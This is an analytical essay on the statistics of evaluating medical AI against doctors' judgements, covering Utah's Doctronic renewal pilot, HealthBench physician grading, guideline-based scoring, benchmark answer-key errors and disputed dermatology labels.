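The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, because only the AI's followed a fixed format. Nobody can tell from the results whether this changed the ratings. The Bangkok researchers had avoided this problem by hiding which treatment was Watson's. K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted and analysed data and helped to conduct the adjudication. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, although Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic.

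The adjudicators also disagreed with one another a good deal. A third adjudicator had to join in 116 visits, including 114 discordant visits (57% of all discordant visits). In each of these visits, one adjudicator might have called a decision optimal and the other inadequate. Zeltzer and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, but they calculated it from the final ratings, which in those 116 visits came after the adjudicators had met to discuss the case. The figure therefore overstates how well they agreed when working alone.

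The definition of "optimal" may have favoured the AI. It required an appropriate diagnosis and treatment in line with guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its system, so the AI and the answer key had a source in common. The adjudicators did allow for context, such as a patient with a borderline sinus infection who was about to travel.

Urinary complaints show how much this could matter. They made up about a fifth of the visits but nearly two-thirds of the AI's net lead (visits where it did better minus visits where the doctor did). The adjudicators preferred the AI in 40.8% of the urinary visits and the doctor in 9.2%. For the other visits, the figures work out at about 16% and 12%. One of the paper's examples of an optimal decision is ordering urine tests for a patient with recurrent infections instead of treating straight away. Following that guideline is probably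 good for patients, but a doctor who skips the test isn't necessarily worse at medicine in general. The researchers didn't follow up with the patients, so they couldn't check whether the tests made a difference.

The AI, the doctors and the adjudicators also had different information. The AI made its recommendations before the video visit, so it missed anything the patient mentioned only to the doctor, such as a recent COVID-19 infection. The adjudicators read a transcript but did not see the video. A doctor who could see that a patient was struggling, or that a red eye looked harmless, may have had a good reason for a decision that looked odd in the transcript.

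The researchers excluded 133 visits, 21% of those with complete records, in which the AI gave no full recommendation because it could not determine confidently whether the patient needed an emergency department. They had also chosen complaints for which earlier work had found the AI accurate. The 77.1% therefore describes the AI on a favourable selection of patients, whereas the doctors had to treat everyone. The study is good evidence that the AI was often right when it disagreed with the doctor, but weak evidence that it was 10 points better than doctors.

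### Utah's test of automatic renewals

In Utah, an AI's agreement with doctors is part of the case for letting it work without them. The American company Doctronic has an AI that renews existing prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI, approved a pilot that started in January 2026. The AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

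The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It recommends a renewal if everything looks routine and otherwise passes the patient to a doctor.

Doctronic had little evidence on renewals when it applied. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a company study of 500 urgent care visits by video. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* repeated the 99.2% figure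 at the launch. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely.

Both percentages can be right only if the treatment plans aligned in about 96% of the visits where the diagnoses differed. Many minor complaints need the same treatment whatever their exact cause, but the figure also suggests a generous definition of "aligned". The Cedars-Sinai study had similar patients but found agreement of 56.8%, because a difference in a single dose or test counted as a disagreement. Two equally good AI systems could get scores this different just because their studies defined agreement differently.

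Experts reviewed the visits in Doctronic's study where the diagnoses differed, and judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them. The proposal does not report how often they preferred the clinician. It also describes no review of the visits where the diagnoses matched, so an error shared by the AI and the clinician would count as a success. Choosing a treatment for a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the evidence from before the launch limited and notes that there were no plans at the time for an independent evaluation.

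The agreement reduces supervision in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. One benchmark in the agreement is the "physician concordance rate", but the agreement sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase, so it is unclear whether 91% or 80% would be enough.

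The number of patients limits what the first two phases can show, regardless of the concordance rate. If the AI makes a dangerous renewal for one patient in 1,000, there is a 29% chance that none of the first 1,250 patients would be affected. The system would then enter phase three with no dangerous renewals on record, and doctors would see at most one in ten of its renewals from that point.

Utah has since approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for about the next 500 afterwards, and supervision then becomes lighter. An error that affects one in 1,000 patients has a 55% chance of not occurring among the first 600. But the AI prescribes only treatments for the skin,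 which are less likely to cause serious harm, and patients have weekly check-ins, so Nolla can see whether the acne improves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla also provides for outside auditors whom the office has vetted.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.

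| | Share of all cases | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 91% | 9% wanted more information |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% | 69% | 31% thought this overcautious |

These results suggest that the AI can tell routine requests from doubtful ones. If we assume that doctors who answered "overcautious" would have renewed the prescription and those who asked for more information would not, the doctors and the AI agreed in 85% of all cases. A program that recommended every renewal would have agreed with the doctors in 74%. Kappa is about 0.61.

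However, the doctors were not an independent check, because they worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's decision before making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

### How a second review raises the score

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The state also reported that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. The increase from 91% to 97% means that the second doctor approved about two-thirds of the renewals the first had questioned.

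Evaluators call this second look at the disagreements alone discrepant resolution. As with the Bengaluru board's review of its disagreements with Watson, it can raise the score but not lower it. If the first review gives agreement *A*, and the second reviewer sides with the AI in a share *q* of the disagreements, the final figure is

$$A + q(1 - A)$$

A second reviewer who tossed a coin for each case would raise 91% to 95.5%.

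To see what a fair second review might have found, suppose that the two doctors are interchangeable, so that each would question 9% of the AI's recommended renewals if they saw all of them. Both question 3%, as in the pilot. For every 100 renewals, the doctors' verdicts would then be:

| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor approves | 85 | 6 | 91 |
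| First doctor questions | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

At least one doctor approves 97 of the renewals, but both approve only 85. The top row includes six renewals that the first doctor approved but the second would have questioned. Nobody looked for these in the pilot, because only the nine in the bottom row went to a second doctor.

The figure of 85 depends on the assumption. The second doctors may have been more senior or more lenient, and they may have known that a colleague had already asked for more information. If they had reviewed the 91 renewals that the first doctor approved and questioned only two, both doctors would have approved 89, and the figure would have stayed at 91 only if they had questioned none.

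The original 91% concordance rate is the best single summary of the pilot, since one doctor normally decides a renewal. But before removing that doctor, the state needs to know why the doctor questioned the other 9%. A missing kidney test matters more for someone on the blood thinner apixaban than for someone on an allergy tablet, yet each counts as one disagreement in the concordance rate.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the disagreements, but it doesn't cover renewals that the AI and the doctor both wrongly approved.

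### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

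The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, and that the AI would have to show consistent safety before the next phase. It invited the board to look at the concordance rates. This answers the concern about patients in phase one but says little about phase three, the phase that worried the board. Concordance also can't settle the board's clinical point. If a patient's blood pressure drug has slowly stopped working, and neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor has a recent measurement, they may agree to renew it every time.

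In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board that concordance rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for use without doctors. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. It also argued that the renewals doctors had questioned were a reason to keep doctors involved. That argument is fair, but the second doctor approved most of these renewals, and some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

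ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that in many practices a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full medical record for every AI renewal would hold the AI to a higher standard than some of the alternatives. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so the requirement would also leave some patients without their medication, which can be dangerous too.

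This is a reasonable argument for allowing the AI to renew prescriptions if it is as safe as current practice. But if doctors often approve renewals without looking closely, their agreement with the AI is weaker evidence that the renewal was right.

### Agreeing as often as doctors agree with each other

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". Evaluators use the same comparison when doctors grade a chatbot's written answers. The pilot's figures fit the claim. If the two doctors are interchangeable, they both approve 85 of every 100 renewals the AI recommends and both reject 3, so they agree with each other on 88, while the AI agrees with one doctor on 91. But the AI had recommended all 100, so a program that approved everything would have done equally well on these cases.

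The comparison works if errors are independent. Let *a* again be the chance that the AI is right and *r* the chance that a doctor is. For a yes/no decision with one right answer, the AI's agreement with a doctor, minus the agreement between two doctors, is

$$(a - r)(2r - 1)$$

As long as doctors are right more than half the time, this is positive exactly when the AI is right more often than they are. An AI that reaches the pass mark is then at least as accurate as the doctors.

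The test fails when doctors make the same errors. Suppose 5% of patients have a problem that makes renewal wrong, but the information the doctors see doesn't reveal it, so every doctor approves. For the other 95%, each doctor is right 95% of the time, and the doctors' errors are independent. Suppose also that two AI systems are equally good with those other patients, but one misses the hidden problems, as the doctors do, and the other finds them all.

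| | Right for the patient | Agreement with a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Another doctor | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| AI that misses the hidden problems | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| AI that finds the hidden problems | 95.3% | 86.0% |

The AI that misses the problems passes, but the one that finds them falls five points short. In practice the better AI might score higher than this, because a reviewer who read its explanation could change their mind. But an evaluator who collected the doctors' decisions separately would see only the lower agreement.

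The renewals in Utah carry this risk because the AI and the reviewing doctors work from much the same information. The 91% is the share of renewals that doctors judged appropriate from what the AI had gathered. The state's memorandum lists what a full medical record might add, including failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy database. A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant. If the patient doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend renewal and the doctors may all agree, however many review the case.

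Some problems in the pilot came to light when members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring recent laboratory results before the AI could renew certain blood thinners. Several doctors and pharmacists had checked the list before the launch, and flecainide had stayed on it. The concordance rate would not have revealed the problem if the reviewing doctors had also thought flecainide was acceptable to renew.

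The pass mark is also easier to reach when doctors are less reliable. Two doctors who each picked 45% of children for surgery at random, as those in New York's tonsil survey almost seemed to, would agree on 50.5% of the children. A program that also picked 45% at random would agree with either doctor just as often, so it would pass.

Utah could learn more from the same reviewers by copying the Cedars-Sinai design. If doctors had approved 164 of 180 recommended renewals and questioned 16, the state could send all 16 and a random 50 of the 164 to a second doctor, counting each of the 50 as 3.28 approvals so that together they represent all 164. The second doctor should not know what the AI or the first doctor had decided. This would estimate how many approvals another doctor would question, but both doctors could still miss the same hidden problem.

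To find those problems, some reviewers need information that the AI did not have. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their full medical record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. If a patient shares the record, a doctor could use it to decide on the renewal, and the state could compare that decision with the AI's. The comparison would miss most patients who have no regular doctor, and they may be the most likely to have hidden problems.

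## HealthBench: doctors as graders of AI answers

In Utah, doctors approve or question a single decision by the AI. A written answer to a patient's question is harder to judge, because it can be right in some respects and wrong in others. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, therefore has a separate physician-written marking scheme for each conversation. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it.

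Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives an example in which a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks what she should know before starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. Another language model, the grader, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, so an answer that meets the first four criteria and has neither fault gets 22/22, or 100%. If it also contains invented clinical information, it gets 14/22, or 64%.

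This score depends on which criteria the physicians chose and whether an answer is judged to meet them. OpenAI's main check of the grader covers only the second judgement.

### Checking the grader against doctors

For the check, physicians judged whether existing answers met 34 widely used criteria, on topics such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Nearly every case was judged by exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

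Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Physicians marked "met" 77.0% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on only 35.4% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.36.

OpenAI used another measure, macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. The score for "met" is the number of cases both raters marked "met", divided by the average of their two "met" counts. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' judgements, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

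OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician in five of the test's seven themes. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698 on the same data, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation that used a subset of only 52 conversations, the physicians did better, reaching 0.728 compared with 0.667 to 0.674 for the graders. Overall, a good grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

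The choice of grader still affects the scores. When Inspect Evals used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as grader, GPT-3.5 scored 22%, compared with OpenAI's published 16%, and o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60%. The o3 result covers only 250 conversations, but a grader that makes more random mistakes would narrow the gap between models in this way.

### How much comes from the doctor

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to find out where the physicians' differences came from. They scored each judgement *y* as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and split it into four parts:

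$$y = \mu + d + c + e$$

Here *μ* is the average, 0.758, *d* is the doctor's general leniency, *c* is how easy the criterion is to meet, and *e* is the residual, the part of *y* that the other terms don't account for. If a doctor marks "met" 5 percentage points more often than colleagues, and answers meet a particular criterion 10 points more often than average, the predicted value is 0.908. If the doctor marks "not met", *y* is 0 and the residual is −0.908. Statistical software finds the variances of *d*, *c* and *e* that best fit all the judgements.

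| Source | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 6.6 points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 16.9 points |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% | 38.4 points |

Differences in doctors' general leniency explain very little of the disagreement. The chance that two doctors disagree about a case is twice the variance within that case. Leniency adds 0.0043 to that variance, so it accounts for about 0.9 of the 22.5 percentage points of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the judgements of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 points.

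Surgeons' choices look different, because some surgeons consistently operate more often than others, and this is an important part of how surgeons differ. The task may explain the contrast, since doctors grading for HealthBench are given a criterion that specifies what to look for, whereas surgeons also have to decide how much risk to accept.

A small share of the variance can still matter. In the earlier example of surgeons whose operation rates had a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, differences between surgeons would account for only 4% of the variance in individual decisions, yet a test set with four such surgeons was typically off by 5 points. HealthBench avoids this problem by using many doctors. If 186 physicians contributed equally, their leniency would typically shift the overall rate by half a point, compared with 3.3 points for four physicians.

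### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual, *e*, as pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise because their formula has no term for the answer being graded. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, two doctors can agree about both, but the difference between the answers is still counted in *e*.

The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual comes from disagreement between doctors. Half the 22.5% rate is 0.1125, which is the variance within cases and 62% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60%, so disagreement accounts for at most 60 of the residual's 81.8 points. The other 22 or so come from differences between answers that both doctors recognised.

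The disagreement may include stable preferences. A doctor might be strict about advice for children and lenient about advice for adults, which would make their overall leniency average. The formula would put both tendencies in the residual, although they would matter a great deal in a test of advice for children.

A further analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas gives some evidence that doctors differ in which criteria they grade more strictly. When they added a term for these differences to their model, it accounted for roughly 8% of the total variance. That was about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion, and more than three times the share of general leniency.

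Researchers would have to give the same doctors the same cases again to separate the remaining preferences from chance, but no doctor in these data graded a case twice. Chance could play a large part. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

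Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare disagreement in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

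This makes sense if doctors fill in missing information in different ways. Suppose someone asks for a painkiller without mentioning their age or other illnesses. One doctor may assume a healthy adult and accept a direct answer, while another may think the AI should have asked first. When medicine has no settled answer to a question, both doctors can easily agree that the AI should say so.

Better conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the effect may also come from the criteria, because conversations with missing information may have had more of the contentious ones. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and on 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty.

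### When a grader agrees with doctors more than they do with each other

In the example of hidden problems in Utah, an AI that shared the doctors' mistakes agreed with them as often as they agreed with one another. A model can agree with doctors even more often than that without being more accurate. Suppose 80% of doctors would mark a certain answer as safe. Two doctors picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A grader that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random doctor 80% of the time, even if the majority is wrong. It agrees more often only because its verdicts don't vary as individual doctors' opinions do.

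Agreement among several graders doesn't prove that their grades are right either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the grading criteria without using human labels made model graders agree more with one another, but no more with people.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes as they filled in the patient's record. Independent physicians and language models, including GPT-4.1, then rated records from the visits.

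| Error | Reduction with AI Consult, rated by physicians | Rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% |

GPT-4.1 may have been the more accurate rater. The published figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Suppose the true rate was 40% and the tool cut it to 31.2%, a reduction of 22%. If the physicians flagged every visit with an error but also a quarter of the visits without one, they would have reported error rates of 55% without the tool and 48.4% with it, a reduction of only 12%.

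But GPT-4.1's ratings could also have overstated the benefit. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 may give higher ratings to the kind of treatment plan that GPT-4o recommends. Both sets of raters also worked from the written record, so a clinician who wrote more complete notes after a warning could get a better rating for the same care.

Patients' results are inconclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial of essentially the same tool. The tool improved documentation and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

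### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a perfect grader can apply only the criteria it has. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They had another model insert one medical error into each of a set of answers from OpenAI's o3, then scored both versions with the same criteria. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored the same as the original.

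Across HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered version. If each tie counts as half a win, the original won in 59.9% of pairs, where 50% would mean the scores didn't distinguish the two. Clinical reviewers who checked a sample thought most of the errors could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors the criteria detected least well. A physician writing criteria in advance can require a correct diagnosis but can't list every wrong number an answer might contain.

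The criteria can also undervalue good short answers. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, while the comparison answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored 49%. The physicians may have left out many details that earn points but that doctors would not normally include in a reply. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of physicians also preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those written by physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. The points system therefore does not fully explain the models' advantage, though OpenAI ran this comparison too.

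A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with AI, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and adjusts scores for the length of the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
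| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI evaluated the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. *JHealthBench-L* has a sensible safeguard when a grader and a model come from the same developer, and also reports the model's rank under a second grader. The newer test also has only about two criteria per case, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used. They found that scores on that sample barely distinguished the original answers from those with inserted errors, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of which model makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

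### Scoring against the spread of opinion

One alternative is to accept that doctors disagree and measure the AI relative to that disagreement. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven physicians and eight language models suggest diagnoses for 360 medical conversations. Their average relative score is

$$\frac{\text{average agreement between the AI and each doctor}}{\text{average agreement between pairs of doctors}}$$

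A score above 1 means the AI agrees with the doctors more than they agree with one another. For their first diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15 and GPT-4o scored 1.13. Comparing a model with several doctors is fairer than comparing it with one, whose opinions may be unusual. But a grader that always sided with the 80% majority would score 1.18 (0.80/0.68), whether or not the majority was right.

Kopanichuk and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" score, which divides the AI's agreement with its closest doctor by the agreement between the two doctors who differ most. They take a score above 1 to mean that the model deserves a place among the experts. That bar is far too low. If those two doctors agree on 30% of cases, a model passes by matching one doctor on 35%, even if it matches the other six on 10%. Adding a careless doctor to the panel can only make the test easier. All eight models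 passed on their first diagnosis, including three whose average relative score was 0.88.

In half of the study's conversations, one expert played a patient with a disease set in advance, and another tried to identify it. That disease was a better reference, because comparing the diagnoses with it would have shown whether the models or the doctors were right more often, but the published scores measure only agreement.

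### Scoring against published recommendations

Bergamaschi and colleagues, mostly at Google, replaced individual doctors' opinions with *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that summarises medical evidence for clinicians. Gemini models turned its articles into 3,200 patient scenarios, each with criteria for a good answer. Another Gemini model graded the answers on a four-point scale, from a major deviation to an acceptable plan.

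With this reference, the answer no longer depends on one doctor's habits, and developers can update the test when the evidence changes. It also shows where a model follows guidance meant for a different region. The researchers wrote paired criteria for 731 scenarios in which the American and international editions differ. On average, the models scored 11.1 points higher by the American criteria. Giving them the right edition to read cut the gap to 5.4 points.

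Those pairs also show the limits of the reference, because the same plan can be right in one edition and wrong in the other. Where evidence is scarce, *BMJ Best Practice* relies on expert opinion, so for some questions on which doctors disagree, an editor has simply chosen one answer. A doctor may also have good reason to depart from the recommendation for a patient with several illnesses.

Nine primary care physicians answered a 200-scenario version of the benchmark. Their plans were fully acceptable in 50.5% of scenarios, rising to 70.0% after they saw an AI's recommendations. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% without assistance on the larger version. Bergamaschi and colleagues caution against treating these results as a contest between AI and doctors. More than half of the physicians' scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, and the grading penalises a missing test more than an unnecessary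 one. A doctor who plans to order a second test only if the first is abnormal may score lower than a model that lists both.

The grader's ratings matched the physicians' in 89.0% of the 200 scenarios, but the researchers had used those scenarios to adjust its instructions. The physicians had rated only one of the AI's plans as a major deviation, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether the grader can recognise a dangerous plan.

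### When a language model writes the answer key

An answer key can contain mistakes even when the correct answer follows from a formula. MedCalc-Bench tests whether AI can read a patient's notes and calculate standard medical scores, such as one for the risk of bleeding. To make its answer key, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes and a program did the arithmetic.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the original version in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, flagged 279 of the 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as probably wrong. In a separate run, it recalculated the answers without seeing the originals. At least 286 of the originals (27.3%) differed from the recalculated answers by more than the benchmark's 5% tolerance or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the notes. If the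 recalculated answers were all correct, a perfect model would score at most 72.7% on the original test. A model that misread the notes the same way GPT-4 did could score higher.

Gemini can make mistakes too, so three physicians calculated the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new keys strongly disagreed. Their answers matched the new key on 37 questions and the old key on 10. This supports most of the corrections they checked, but it doesn't give the error rate for the whole test, because these were the most disputed questions.

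Wrong answers also harm models trained on them. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on the original answers reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for one trained on the recalculated answers. The recalculated answers also include "unknown" for cases where the notes lack a necessary fact. With the original answers, a model could be rewarded for inventing that fact.

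## Skin photographs and knee X-rays: labels that experts dispute

Physicians could correct the answer key to MedCalc-Bench because a bleeding score calculated from a formula has one right answer. But a photograph of a spot on the skin often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, so dermatologists who see only the picture may each name several possibilities. Developers usually reduce those lists to a single label before they score a model.

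In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, most of them at Google, kept the dermatologists' full lists of possible diagnoses and scored models against many possible answer keys. Each case had three photographs from ordinary cameras, and a model had to choose among 419 skin conditions.

### From six lists to one label

In one of their cases, the main candidates were a haemangioma, which is a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer. Six dermatologists ranked the possibilities like this:

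| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising (tied) | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

The standard method gives 1 point to a first choice, 1/2 to a second and 1/3 to a third, and splits the points between tied conditions. Haemangioma gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83 points, and melanoma gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33. The six doctors give a total of 8.67 points, so haemangioma has 33% and melanoma 27%. Haemangioma becomes the correct answer in the key, and a model that never considers cancer can get full marks.

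That result depends on how the doctors' lists are scored. A doctor who ranks three conditions gives out 1.83 points in total, compared with 1 point for a doctor who names only one, so longer lists count for more. If we scale each doctor's points to add up to 1, melanoma comes first, with 31.6% to haemangioma's 30.3%. Few readers of an accuracy figure would know that this scoring choice determines whether the reference answer is cancer.

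### Scoring against many possible keys

Stutz and colleagues prefer a method that starts from how a doctor might write such a list. Every condition has a plausibility, and the plausibilities add up to 1. The doctor picks a first choice with those probabilities, crosses it out, and picks the second choice from what remains. Suppose the plausibilities are 50% for haemangioma, 30% for melanoma and 20% for an ordinary mole. The chance that a doctor lists haemangioma and then melanoma is

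$$0.5 \times \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.3$$

A computer draws many sets of plausibilities that could have produced the lists, choosing better-fitting sets more often. One draw might put haemangioma at 40% and melanoma at 30%, and another might put them at 32% and 37%. In each draw, the most plausible condition serves as the answer key, and a model earns a point if its top three diagnoses include it. The model's score is its average over 1,000 draws.

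For the patient above, model A suggested an atypical mole, a haemangioma or an ordinary mole. Model B suggested a haemangioma, an ordinary mole or a melanoma. Both were right when scored against the single label. Over the draws, model A scored 70% and model B 100%, because model A had left out melanoma, which was the leading diagnosis in about 30% of the draws.

The evaluator has to choose how much to trust the doctors. Raising the trust setting is roughly like treating each list as if several doctors had submitted it, so the sampled labels vary less. With unlimited trust, the method returns a single label. Nobody knows the right setting, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of them.

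At a medium setting, the leading diagnosis was clearly unstable in at least a quarter of the cases. One model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points across draws of the answer key. Scores against the single label were usually higher than the average over the draws, by as much as several points. A gap of that size could decide a comparison between two models, but a buyer should compare them within each draw, because a draw that lowers one model's score will often lower the other's.

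Scores fell much further when a model had to name the same two or three leading conditions as the draw. The order of the four models also changed, so a developer who cared about the second and third diagnoses might pick a different model. Those diagnoses matter in practice, because a doctor may order a test for the second one. (All four models had learned from labels made with the standard points method, which may have helped them when the same method supplied the key.)

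Single labels can also make a model look more cautious than it is. Some systems output a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one with a stated probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports a skin-condition study in which such sets were tuned on voted labels to cover the answer 72% of the time. They fell short of that target by 10% on average when tested against the experts' full range of opinion.

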